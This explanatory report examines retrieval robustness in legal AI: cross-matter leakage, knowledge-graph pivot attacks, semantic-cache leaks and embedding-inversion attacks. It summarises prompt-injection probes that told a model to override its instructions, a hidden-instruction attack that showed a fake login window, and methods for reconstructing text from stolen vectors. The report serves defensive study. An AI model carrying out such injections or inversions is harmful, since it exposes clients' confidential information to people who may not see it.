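# Robustness of embedding-based retrieval in legal AI: leakage between client matters, planted documents, confused entities and missed authority

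## How does a legal AI system find text, and what must it keep apart?

Embedding-based retrieval searches documents by meaning instead of by exact words. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Law firms and legal publishers use this kind of search to find contracts, memos, statutes and court decisions. Often a language model then writes an answer from the passages found.

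Embedding-based retrieval ranks texts by their similarity to a query. Lawyers also need to know which client a text belongs to, who may read it, whether it is authentic and whether a court must follow it. Two texts can be very similar and still differ on all of these points. In this report, a retrieval system is robust if it keeps such texts apart, even when someone has misfiled or planted one of them.

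### From a document to an answer

A forty-page contract covers too many topics for one embedding to represent well, so software first cuts it into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and embeds each one separately. Chunks are the usual unit of retrieval, but *CoCoLex* (2025), a paper on generating legal text, points out that retrieval can also work on single tokens or on entities such as companies. Where the cuts fall matters because contracts tend to name the parties on the first page and call them "the Supplier" and "the Customer" from then on. A chunk from page 30 may therefore contain a complete clause but nothing to show whose contract it is.

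An embedding model, a neural network trained on many pairs of related texts, converts each chunk into a vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. The system stores the vectors in an index, normally with the text of the chunks beside them. That stored text is a confidentiality problem. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, tells them that these databases often keep confidential information verbatim for long periods, and that a separate company may be running the database behind the scenes.

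When a question comes in, the same model embeds it, and the system compares the question's vector q with each chunk's vector d. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their direction counts. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. No particular score means "relevant", since a 0.8 may indicate a near-duplicate in one model and only a shared topic in another, so most systems rank the chunks instead of applying a fixed cutoff. Top-k retrieval returns the k highest-scoring chunks, with k often between 5 and 20. Unless the designer adds a minimum score, the search returns k chunks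 however poor they are, even when the right document is missing from the index.

Comparing a question with every chunk in an index of ten million, each stored as a vector of a thousand numbers, takes ten billion multiplications. Large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search. One common design links each vector to some of its near neighbours in advance, then follows those links towards the question, checking only a small fraction of the index. This is much faster, but it sometimes misses a chunk that an exhaustive comparison would have found.

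Keyword search is older and still widespread. Its standard scoring formula, BM25, adds up a contribution from each word t of the question that occurs in the chunk:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |d| is the chunk's length and L is the average length of all chunks. IDF(t) is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer in the collection. The constants k₁ (commonly about 1.2) and b (about 0.75) control how much repetition and length affect the score. In a chunk of average length, ten occurrences of a word add less than twice as much to the score as one occurrence. BM25 is good at finding docket numbers, section numbers and unusual names, but it does badly when the question mentions a "cap" and the contract says that liability "shall not exceed" a sum. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented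 Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) notes that legal search has traditionally relied on Boolean queries (words joined by AND, OR and NOT) and curated metadata, and that neural retrieval sometimes returns cases that are similar in meaning but irrelevant.

Many systems run both searches and merge the lists, which is called hybrid search. A popular method scores each chunk by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list. A chunk ranked second in both lists scores about 0.0323, beating a chunk ranked first in one and tenth in the other, which scores about 0.0307. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a chunk together, may then reorder the best fifty or hundred candidates. The embedding model, by contrast, processes each chunk before anyone asks a question.

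In the last step, the system puts the surviving chunks in front of the user's question and sends the whole text to the language model, which answers from it. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced this design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in 2020. The model has access only to the parts of the files that the search returned. If the search returns the wrong chunk, the model can still give a fluent answer, and to the user it looks much like one based on the right chunk.

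*The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025) compared 21 embedding models on ten sets of legal queries from six jurisdictions. It scored them with NDCG@10, which measures how near the top of the first ten results the relevant passages appear. The best model scored 86.03 out of 100 overall, with 91.48 on regulatory texts and 82.96 on judicial ones. A Google model that led a broad multilingual benchmark came seventh on this one, so general performance did not fully predict legal performance. Isaacus, the company behind the study, also makes the winning model, which led the runner-up by only 0.32 points, so the order at the very top deserves little weight. More importantly for robustness, all ten datasets test only relevance, and none contains restricted files or planted documents.

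Good source material does not guarantee a good answer either. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced New Jersey defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google RAG application loaded with a small set of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66% of the outputs, including invented citations, wrong references to the sources and a poor grasp of legal nuance. Newer models may well do better, but generation can add errors of its own, so a wrong answer alone does not prove that the search failed.

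### Clients, matters and walls

A law firm divides its work into matters. A matter is one piece of legal work for one client, such as a lawsuit or an acquisition, with its own file and team. A large client may have dozens open at once. The files sit in a document management system, a database that records which matter each document belongs to and who may open it. Pereyra (2026), writing for the legal AI vendor Harvey in *Agents and Ethical Walls*, observes that firms already file every document under a matter and bill every hour to one.

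Two bodies of law protect what is in the files, and people outside the profession often confuse them. Attorney-client privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice out of court proceedings. The related work-product doctrine protects what a lawyer prepares for litigation, especially the lawyer's own thinking. The ethical duty of confidentiality is wider. According to a comment in the Washington Courts' *Rules of Professional Conduct (RPC)*, privilege and work product apply where someone seeks evidence from the lawyer in a proceeding, while the duty of confidentiality also applies in other situations.

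The scope of a lawyer's duty of confidentiality depends on the jurisdiction. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules, which are binding only once a state adopts them, usually with changes. Model Rule 1.6 covers all information relating to a representation, even if it is generally known, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*. The ABA's *Rule 1.6* lists exceptions, including a lawyer's need to defend against a claim by the client. The District of Columbia's rule is narrower. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.6* protects "confidences", meaning privileged information, and "secrets", meaning other information from the professional relationship that the client wants kept private or whose disclosure would embarrass or harm the client.

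A signed supply contract in a client's file is confidential, but it is ordinarily not privileged, because the other side has a copy and nobody wrote it to get legal advice. A search tool that withheld only documents labelled "privileged" would still return it.

A comment to the ABA's confidentiality rule lets lawyers in a firm discuss a client's affairs with each other in the course of the firm's practice, unless the client has confined the information to particular lawyers. So a search result from another matter is not automatically a breach. It becomes a problem if the firm or the client has barred the reader from seeing it, or if the text ends up in work for someone else. The D.C. rule also forbids a lawyer to use a client's confidence or secret for the advantage of a third person, which would include another client.

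A leak is not always a violation. In 2012, as recounted in JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, the ABA added paragraph (c) to Rule 1.6, which requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized disclosure or access. Under the accompanying comment, a disclosure despite such efforts is not itself a violation. The precautions a firm took, and the evidence it kept of them, therefore matter nearly as much as the outcome.

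Conflicts of interest lead to stricter barriers. Lawyers generally may not act against a current client, or against a former client in a related matter, and Model Rule 1.10 extends one lawyer's conflict to the whole firm. Maine's version, *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 1.10*, makes an exception for a conflict that a lawyer brought from a previous firm, if the new firm promptly screens that lawyer from the matter and pays the lawyer none of the fee. Such a screen is an ethical wall, which keeps named people within a firm away from a matter.

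Pereyra gives three typical occasions for a wall: a partner arrives from a competitor with knowledge of an opposing client; a firm acts for a buyer and also for a competitor of the company being bought; or an associate moves from a team defending a company to a team suing it. A wall does not resolve all three conflicts in every jurisdiction. The Illinois State Bar Association's page *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* summarises an opinion under which screening is available only when a lawyer joins a firm and cannot insulate existing members from each other's conflicts. On that reading, the associate's move would need more than a wall, most likely the client's consent. Firms enforce their walls with conflict-checking software, access lists in the document management system, restricted email groups and written notices. If a wall fails, a court can disqualify the whole firm from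 the case.

Bar bodies have started to apply these duties to AI, focusing at first on disclosure outside the firm. In Ethics Opinion 388, from April 2024, the D.C. Bar tells lawyers to ask whether the provider or other outsiders will see what they type in, and whether it could appear in answers to later users. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee addressed exposure inside the firm, warning that a tool that learns from its users' input could reveal one client's information to colleagues on other matters, including colleagues behind an ethical wall. A retrieval index can cause the same exposure without learning, because it stores the text and returns it.

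The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to addressing the retrieval problem. It discusses AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human prompting and may have standing access to a firm's email, client files and document management system. It warns that badly configured agents may disclose confidential information "across different matters". The guidance makes the lawyer responsible for limiting access and for monitoring, but it specifies no technical test or tolerable error rate. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which followed in October, has separate entries for confidentiality, conflicts of interest and agentic AI.

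These rules are all American, but other countries have counterparts, and their lawyers face similar doubts. Diab (2026), in *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?*, reports that Canadian lawyers at small firms find general chatbots useful but are unsure whether they may upload client documents to them. In Australia, courts had not yet tested privilege over AI-assisted work when Adhikari (2026), in *The AI question your firm's risk committee hasn't thought to ask*, urged firms to keep records of how they use AI.

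Published law has to be sorted differently, by whether a court must follow it or may merely consider it. On questions of federal law, a federal trial court in California must follow decisions of the US Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above it. These decisions are called controlling, or binding, authority. A decision of the appeals court in New York on the same question is persuasive authority, which the judge can adopt or ignore. Lawyers need the controlling decisions even when these hurt their client, and in some circumstances they must tell the court about them.

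### Two indemnity caps

An invented example shows how retrieval can conflict with a lawyer's duties. A lawyer representing a buyer of software services in Matter A asks, "What is the cap on the supplier's indemnity?" An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and the cap is the most that the promisor has to pay. The firm keeps all its matters in one index. The right clause, in A's contract, scores 0.82, but a clause from Matter B, which belongs to a different client and uses nearly the same contract template, scores 0.86. These scores correspond to angles of about 35 and 31 degrees between each clause's vector and the question's.

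A plain top-1 search returns B. If A's cap is $2 million and B's is $5 million, the language model will report $5 million and cite a real clause from B's contract. The gap of 0.04 may have a trivial cause, such as B's contract using the word "cap" where A's says "aggregate liability shall not exceed", or A's chunk including half of the next clause.

The usual refinements do not reliably help. With k set to 2, the search finds the right clause but also passes B's text to the model. A reranker scores each clause on how well it answers the question, and both answer it well. Keyword search may rank B's clause further ahead because of the word "cap". A better embedding model may not help either. One of the datasets that Butler and colleagues built pairs descriptions of 45 types of clause with two examples of each, so a model earns a high score by placing both examples close to the description.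 The designers of these models want two indemnity caps from unrelated contracts to be close together.

A similarity score leaves at least four questions open. One is whether the user may see the text. The answer depends on access lists and conflict records and can't be inferred from the wording of B's clause. If the lawyer isn't cleared for Matter B, returning the clause is cross-matter leakage. Pereyra goes further and holds that an agent that reads a document behind a wall has already caused a breach, even if no lawyer sees the output. This is a vendor's view and he cites no ruling for it, but a cautious firm would probably plan on that basis.

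If the lawyer works on both matters and has clearance for both, nothing has leaked, but the answer is still wrong because it concerns the wrong party. A permissions check will not catch this error, called entity confusion. Preventing it requires information about whose contract each chunk comes from, which the chunk itself may lack.

Whether the text is genuine is another separate question. Someone on the other side of the deal could slip a fake amendment raising the cap into a batch of shared documents, worded to match the question a lawyer would probably ask. It would become a third chunk, in Matter A's own file, and might score 0.90. Adding documents to a collection so that a search will wrongly return them is called corpus poisoning. The lawyer is allowed to see this chunk and it names the right parties, so only a record of who added it, when, and whether anyone signed it can expose it.

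Finally, the lawyer may ask whether a court would enforce the cap at all. If the case belongs in a California court under California law, the nearest text could easily be a New York decision about an almost identical clause, which the California judge is free to disregard. The decision that controls the case might concern a gym membership and share few words with a software contract. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues more generally that whether a legal answer is correct depends on which rule was in force on a given date, its level in the legal hierarchy and the institutional act that gave it force. According to the paper, earlier legal AI made up citations, while systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, an error that a lawyer who checks only that the case exists will not notice.

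## Why does a search return another client's documents?

A similarity search ranks texts by how well they match the query, regardless of who is asking, while permission to read them depends on access policies that have nothing to do with the match. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) calls this the relevance-authorization gap. Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, write about "tenants", meaning customers or departments that share one computer system. In a law firm's index of all its work, each matter is in effect a tenant.

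### Relevance and permission

Arceo and Narsing state a condition for secure retrieval. For a query q from a user u, the system may return only the documents in this set:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

D is the whole collection, θ is the lowest relevance score that counts as a match, and P is the access policy, which gives "permit" or "deny" for each pair of user and document. A plain vector search applies the relevance threshold but not the access policy.

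Tuning the similarity search does not make up for the lack of a filter by client. In the example of the two indemnity caps, the other client's clause scored higher than the right one, so any threshold high enough to exclude it also excludes the right clause.

Law firms are especially exposed because they reuse their own drafting. A firm that has negotiated 200 software contracts from one template holds about 200 versions of the same indemnity cap, which differ in the names, the sums and a few negotiated words. The nearest text to any one version is usually another version. Suppose all 200 are in one index, one belongs to the lawyer's matter, and the search returns ten chunks. Even if the search ranks the right clause first, the other nine results are other clients' caps, so a leak doesn't require a ranking error. If the clauses are so alike that their order is close to random, the right one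 appears in the top ten only about one time in twenty.

The condition is incomplete for legal work because P depends on the user and the document but not on the matter the lawyer is working on. A lawyer cleared for both matters could therefore receive B's clause while drafting for A. A law firm needs something closer to P(u, m, d), where m is the current matter.

The policy behind P may also be looser than a firm assumes. Pereyra writes that document management systems often "fail open", meaning that they grant access when they can't determine whether a user should have it, and log the event for later review. Pereyra considers this reasonable for people, who might recognise at once that they have opened a file from the wrong matter. But an AI search that inherits these permissions applies the same leniency to every chunk in the collection.

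### An experiment with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing measured the gap with three synthetic tenants, named finance, engineering and legal. Each had 100 documents of about 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with a controlled amount of topic overlap. They compared four set-ups. The search either applied an access check or did not, and either the user's own application or the server ran the agent's working loop, in which the model requests a search, reads the results and decides what to do next.

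Each set-up received 300 queries from users entitled to the answers and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user's query for engineering documents. A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one forbidden chunk. The access check reduced the share of probes that leaked from 98–100% to zero, regardless of where the loop ran.

The first figure is less surprising than it looks, because every probe asked for another tenant's material, that material was in the searched collection, and a single forbidden chunk counted as a leak. The figure therefore applies to someone looking for other people's files rather than a lawyer asking about her own. A second test is probably closer to the lawyer's case. It used artificial embeddings in which different tenants' texts had a similarity of about 0.95, as might be expected from a shared template, and 52% of queries run without an access check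 leaked. The access check also raised the share of relevant chunks in the first five results from 20% to 43%, because other tenants' near-duplicates no longer took up places.

The zero follows partly from Arceo and Narsing's assumptions that the login system identifies every user correctly, every document is labelled with its true owner and the database applies filters faithfully. If all of that holds, a filtered search can't return a forbidden chunk, so the experiment mainly tested whether their code implemented the design correctly. A law firm can't assume the labels are correct, because a paralegal might file B's contract under Matter A, and the check would then pass it.

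A search can also expose another client's information when every document is labelled correctly. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval-augmented generation, notes that people often put sensitive information into documents without realising that a system will later index them. For example, an associate might write in a memo for Matter A that another client, B, accepted a $5 million cap last spring. The memo is correctly labelled as A's, but that sentence contains B's confidential information.

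Each set-up also received 90 prompt-injection probes, which are texts designed to make a language model disregard its instructions. Some told the model to override its instructions, while others impersonated someone in another role, posed as debugging requests or manipulated the conversation's context. Without the access check, 72 of the 90 (80%) retrieved another tenant's data when the user's application ran the loop, and 56 (62%) did so when the server ran it. With the check, none of the probes retrieved another tenant's data.

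These attacks leaked less often than the plain questions. Arceo and Narsing attribute the leaks to normal relevance ranking, so the hostile wording probably contributed nothing and may have made the queries match the documents less closely. This also explains why the check worked, since it ran before any text reached the model and no prompt can make a model repeat a chunk it never received.

The check also stopped every leak when the user's application ran the loop, but only because the application called a search function that applies the access check. If the server also has a search function without the check, a user who modifies the application, an intruder who takes it over, or a programmer who makes a mistake can call that one instead. The server then returns whatever matches, and leakage goes back to 100%. When the server runs the loop, the application can still supply the question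 but has no control over how the search runs.

The authors tested their own open-source framework, OGX, with synthetic documents and a mock login service, and no real firm took part. They write that companies in telecommunications, insurance and several other industries use the framework, but all their leakage figures come from the test system. They also exclude some threats, including insiders with infrastructure access and leaks through timing or caches. The experiment is good evidence that an unfiltered shared index leaks and that a correctly working filter stops the search from leaking, but it doesn't measure how often a law firm's filter works correctly.

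### Agents that use their own permissions

A search filter does not stop text from reaching a language model in other ways. Several of these involve what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program with broad access that acts for a user with narrow access but applies its own permissions instead of the user's.

AI agents fit this description. An agent that logs in to the document management system under its own account can open whatever that account can open, no matter who gave it the task. *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Cravath, describes a corporate version. A human-resources agent may need access to personnel databases, and employees from other departments may then ask it questions.

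Pereyra makes a similar point in arguing for ethical walls around agents. An agent asked to review the buyer's representations in a purchase agreement might pull 50 documents from the firm's files, deciding for itself which ones to read. Some may belong to another matter, because someone misfiled them or because the company being bought has the same name as an existing client. According to Pereyra, a human lawyer knows to stop there, but an agent processes whatever it retrieves, going through hundreds of documents in a few minutes, too fast for a supervisor to follow. An agent should therefore "fail closed", skipping any document it can't confirm as part of the matter and flagging the doubt.

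Harvey sells a product with ethical walls of this kind, and Pereyra cites no incident or measurement to support the claim. The comparison is also too generous to lawyers, since someone who recognises the wrong file has usually read some of it already. Still, Arceo and Narsing describe the same mechanism from the engineering side, and it doesn't depend on whose software the firm buys.

### Links between documents

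Some systems extend vector search with a knowledge graph, a network that connects each chunk to the people, companies and things it mentions. Vector search finds the first chunks, and the system then follows their connections to collect related text. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) tested such a system on 1,000 synthetic documents belonging to four tenants. The vector search applied its filter correctly and leaked nothing. But once the system followed the graph, about 95% of 500 queries retrieved another tenant's text or text above the user's clearance.

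The search reaches another client's documents in two steps. It goes from a chunk that the user is allowed to read to the graph entry for a supplier mentioned there, then follows that entry's links to every other chunk that names the supplier, including chunks in other tenants' files. The chunks carried owner labels, but the supplier's entry had none, since a shared supplier belongs to no single tenant. The software checked permissions only once, before following these links. Thornton's figures imply that each query passed about 110 items to the model, of which an average of roughly 16 to 19 were forbidden to the user. The queries were ordinary, and nobody had planted anything.

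The leakage rate depends on how much the tenants have in common. Thornton had written 15 shared entities into the synthetic documents, so the 95% partly reflects that design. On 50,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, divided by department, the rate was 69.5%. On annual reports from 20 companies, divided by sector, it was 8.5%. The same banks, expert witnesses and opposing firms turn up repeatedly in a law firm's matters, which suggests a rate nearer to Enron's, though this is a guess. Checking permission again at each step brought the leakage to zero in all three collections.

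### Memory and caches

An assistant that remembers earlier work can leak documents without searching. Suppose a lawyer asks about Matter B on Monday and the firm bars the lawyer from that matter on Tuesday. Searches will then exclude B's documents, but the passages retrieved on Monday are still in the saved conversation, which the model processes again with every new question. Arceo and Narsing call this context accumulation and recommend checking permissions at every turn.

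Pereyra describes the same problem with agents that work for weeks. An agent encounters a fact in Matter A and is later assigned to Matter B, across an ethical wall. He says that under current ethics rules the earlier context "unambiguously" contaminates the new work. His argument doesn't support a claim that strong, because the rules concern what lawyers know and disclose, and he cites no authority for treating a program's stored notes as a lawyer's knowledge. A firm would still be unwise to become the test case.

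Caches, which store earlier results for reuse, can also expose one client's information to another. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies semantic caches, which Amazon and Microsoft both provide. These store each answer with the embedding of the question that produced it. When a new question's embedding is similar enough to a stored one, the system returns the old answer instead of making another expensive call to the language model.

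In a law firm, this could go wrong without an attacker. A lawyer on Matter B asks for the cap on the supplier's indemnity and gets the answer $5 million. A lawyer on Matter A later asks the same question in the same words. The similarity between the two questions is 1, so a cache placed in front of the whole system returns Matter B's figure. No search takes place, so the access check never runs.

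The paper gives a lower bound on how often a match is wrong. Let h be the probability that an incoming question matches a stored answer, and c the probability that the stored answer is correct for an incoming question. Then at least 1 − c/h of the matches are wrong. If lawyers on 50 matters ask about the cap equally often and in identical words, every question matches, so h is 1. The stored answer is correct for only one of the 50 matters, so c is 0.02, and at least 98% of the matches give a lawyer the wrong matter's answer. The paper's experiments tested deliberate attacks, in which a crafted question made the cache serve the attacker's stored response to a victim, with a hit rate of 86%. Separate caches would prevent both problems but be somewhat less efficient, and a law firm would need one for each matter, since one lawyer may work on several.

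*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) traces leaks of this kind to cache keys (the labels a cache uses to file its entries) that don't specify the tenant or session. The paper warns that an agent may then use the leaked data in later reasoning or pass it to another tool.

A different kind of cache usually leaks less. Servers that run language models often keep their intermediate calculations for the opening words of recent prompts, so a prompt that begins the same way gets a faster reply. The speed can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text, and researchers have used these timing differences to reconstruct other users' prompts. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) argues that a provider can't solve this by hiding cache hits, because the saved work remains. It recommends giving each group of users who trust one another its own "salt", a value mixed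 into the cache key so that only prompts from that group match. It also recommends that the software layer that knows the boundaries between groups should set them. At a law firm, that layer is the system holding the matter records, since a model provider can't know that two lawyers at the firm are on opposite sides of an ethical wall.

### Fetching a record by its identifier

Databases generally let a program fetch a record directly by its identifier. The software for this is often separate from the search software, so a firm can secure one and overlook the other. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) identifies such a gap in MemClaw, a live service that stores shared notes for teams of AI agents.

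The experiment used four groups of six agents, all within one customer's account. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one for its group and one for itself, and all 24 agents then tried to obtain all eight secrets. The rules allowed 28 of these 192 attempts.

The authors also ran a smaller test of direct fetching, using accounts at different trust levels. An agent needs trust level 2 to read another group's records. On May 30, 2026, a level-1 agent requested another group's record by its identifier and received it. The service had identified the agent correctly, but the function that returned the record checked only that the request came from the right customer. It did not check the agent's group, its trust level or the restrictions on the record.

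The operator fixed the fault the next day. In the re-test, all 36 attempts by level-1 agents to read across groups failed, and all 36 by level-2 agents succeeded, as they should. The service now responds to a forbidden request as though there were no such record, so the agent doesn't learn that the record exists. The evidence for the original fault is weaker than the evidence for the repair because it consists of only a few requests and an inspection of the code, and nobody can repeat the test now that the service has changed.

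Search in the same service returned other groups' secrets in 72 of the 164 attempts that should have failed (44%), even though it had a filter. The authors ran those searches with a key valid for the whole customer account, so the figure may overstate what an agent with its own restricted account would have obtained. A separate test in the same study found no leaks between groups in 80 attempts. The re-test covered only direct fetching, so the 44% figure for search has not been updated.

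Margalit and colleagues built both the service and the test, and their report is more credible because it describes a fault in their own product. They found the fault within a single customer's account. They expect the boundary between customers to hold but did not test it. This matters to law firms because a firm that buys an AI service is the customer, and its matters are subdivisions within its account. A vendor can truthfully promise that no customer sees another's data and still have no working barrier between two matters at the same firm.

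### What separate systems leave behind

Giving each tenant its own model, database and storage removes most of these routes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, built such a system for three departments, and none of their prompts extracted one department's data from another's model. When they attacked the surrounding infrastructure, guessed or leaked passwords opened a department's database in 2 of 35 attempts, and 2 of 20 log entries visible to one department exposed leaked data.

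The system was also supposed to destroy each session's data after use. Deletion on the user's device failed in 3 of 30 runs, when the program crashed or the operating system interrupted it. Remote deletion failed in 4 of 30, because of lost connections, a server crash and a locked file. There were too few runs to give reliable rates, and the designers were testing their own system, but these faults are common. A firm that keeps a separate search index for each matter may still store text from several matters in a shared log.

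### Documented incidents

A brief web search found no court ruling, regulator's decision or law firm's statement describing a similarity search that gave one client's text to someone working for another client. The closest cases involve legal AI or confidential documents, but a different kind of failure.

*How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025) describes how a security researcher found a flaw at Filevine, a legal software company valued at over a billion dollars. A web address that required no login returned an administrator's key to a law firm's entire file store. A search there for "confidential" produced nearly 100,000 results. The researcher reported the flaw in October 2025, and Filevine confirmed the repair in November. After talking to the company, the researcher added that the incident involved a single firm and a non-production system. The key would have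 exposed all of that firm's matters at once without any similarity search, so a filter on search results would not have helped.

PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes how hidden instructions could make Vincent AI, a legal research tool, show users a fake login window. PromptArmor states that its findings do not include any data transfer between tenants.

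In two other cases, people gave confidential material to a chatbot themselves, and no search across matters was involved. DLA Piper (2026) summarises a US ruling against a man named Heppner, who had used a general-purpose chatbot to prepare about 31 documents on his own legal case. Judge Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect them. Information Security Buzz reports a UK tribunal's warning that uploading confidential documents to a tool such as ChatGPT breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege.

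The most vivid story is one that Norris and colleagues present as a hypothetical. An intern tells a new company chatbot that he sits on the board, asks about strategy and receives a list of acquisition targets from old board minutes. Anonymous accounts of breaches at unnamed firms are no better as evidence, because nobody can check them.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such leaks are rare. A lawyer who receives the wrong client's indemnity cap may not notice the mistake, and so never report it. A firm that does discover the mistake has good reason to handle it privately, because it owes confidentiality to both clients and has its reputation to protect.

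## What can stored embeddings reveal without a document being opened?

In the failures described so far, a person or program receives text from the wrong file. A vector database can also reveal client information without anyone opening a document, because embeddings keep much of the meaning of the texts they were made from.

Some organisations keep documents on their own servers and send only the vectors to an outside search service. The service finds the nearest vectors and returns their identifiers, and the organisation looks up the text itself. The service never receives readable text, but a vector is large enough to encode all of a short clause. A vector from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small contains 1,536 numbers and takes up about 6,000 bytes at the usual precision, while a 500-character clause takes up about 500 bytes.

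Most indexes store the text beside the vectors, so anyone who copies such an index can read the text without attacking the vectors. The attacks below matter when the text is stored elsewhere or encrypted, or when a firm guards its vectors less carefully than its files.

### Guessing the text behind a vector

Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text from its embedding. An attacker with a stolen vector e and access to the embedding model φ looks for the text x̂ whose own embedding is closest to e:

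x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, a method for recovering text from a stolen embedding. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so vec2text starts with a guess and corrects it. One neural network makes the first guess from the stolen vector alone. The attacker embeds the guess with the model that produced the stolen vector and compares the two embeddings. A second network receives both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected version. The attacker embeds that version and repeats the process, up to 50 times. If the similarity between the two embeddings is exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly the original text, because different texts almost never share an embedding.

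Vec2text's initial guess never exactly matched the original text in tests on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an openly available model. After 50 rounds of revision, keeping several candidates at each round, it recovered 92% of the passages word for word. On hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented patient names, it recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names.

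In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to two commercial models, text-embedding-3-small and mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained the attack on about 8.8 million short web passages, then tested it on 800 texts from each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long. They allowed up to five corrections and kept only one candidate at a time. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

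| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The 47.4% figure calls for some caution because those texts are requests to a chatbot about health, not medical records, and many probably use stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". A language model can complete such phrases with little help from the vector, and Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack without the vector to measure how much text it would still recover. They also trained each attack only once and did not measure how often it recovered names or sums of money. However, Morris and colleagues got far more exact matches by keeping several candidates, so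 a determined attacker would probably beat these figures. Training the attack on text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which is within reach of a small criminal group.

Lawyers' questions resemble these test texts more than their contracts do. For example, "What is the cap on the supplier's indemnity?" has 44 characters. A semantic cache stores the embedding of every question it has answered, so it may be easier to invert than the document index. The questions can also be sensitive in themselves, such as "Can the board remove the CEO before the merger closes?"

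### From a sentence to a contract clause

A 500-character chunk has roughly 100 to 125 tokens, about seven times the length of the texts Elaasar and Lopes used. Exact recovery falls steeply as texts get longer. Morris and colleagues tested embeddings from ada-002, an older OpenAI model, and exactly recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of passages of about 81 tokens.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the longer test in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and got 8.1%. They then tried the attack on four collections of news and scientific text, with passages of about 127 tokens, unlike the web passages used in training. The word overlap between reconstruction and original was between 36 and 44 on a scale from 0 to 100, and words like "the" and "of" must account for much of that. None of these experiments used contracts, but the results make word-for-word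 recovery of a whole contract chunk look unlikely with the published attack. They also found that the attack works best at the length it was trained on, so someone who trained it on 500-character clauses from public contracts might do better.

Exact recovery is too strict a test for a law firm, because the duty of confidentiality covers information as well as wording. A client's name next to the word "acquisition" may be enough to do harm. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack called ZSinvert that aims to recover the gist of a text from its embedding. A language model generates text piece by piece, and the attacker keeps the continuations whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector. The attack does not need retraining for each embedding model, and it took about 30 seconds per email on one graphics processor.

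Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tried to reconstruct the first 32 tokens of Enron emails from their embeddings. GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions, depending on the embedding model, leaked "any information" about the original. That is a low bar, but the reconstruction of a note congratulating someone on a promotion to "MD" was garbled and still preserved both the promotion and the title. On web passages, with an extra correction step, word-overlap scores stayed near 50 for lengths from 16 to 128 tokens, so the gist seems to hold up better than the wording as passages get longer.

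Standard contracts may be vulnerable to a simpler attack, which none of these papers tested. Someone who has the firm's template already knows most of the text, and can fill in different names and sums, embed each version and see which comes closest to the stolen vector. A thousand plausible sums and a hundred possible counterparties make 100,000 versions, which would cost a little over a dollar to embed at the 2023 OpenAI price that Morris and colleagues cite. Negotiated changes would weaken the match, and the attacker would have to split the text at the same points as the firm's software.

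### What the attacker must already have

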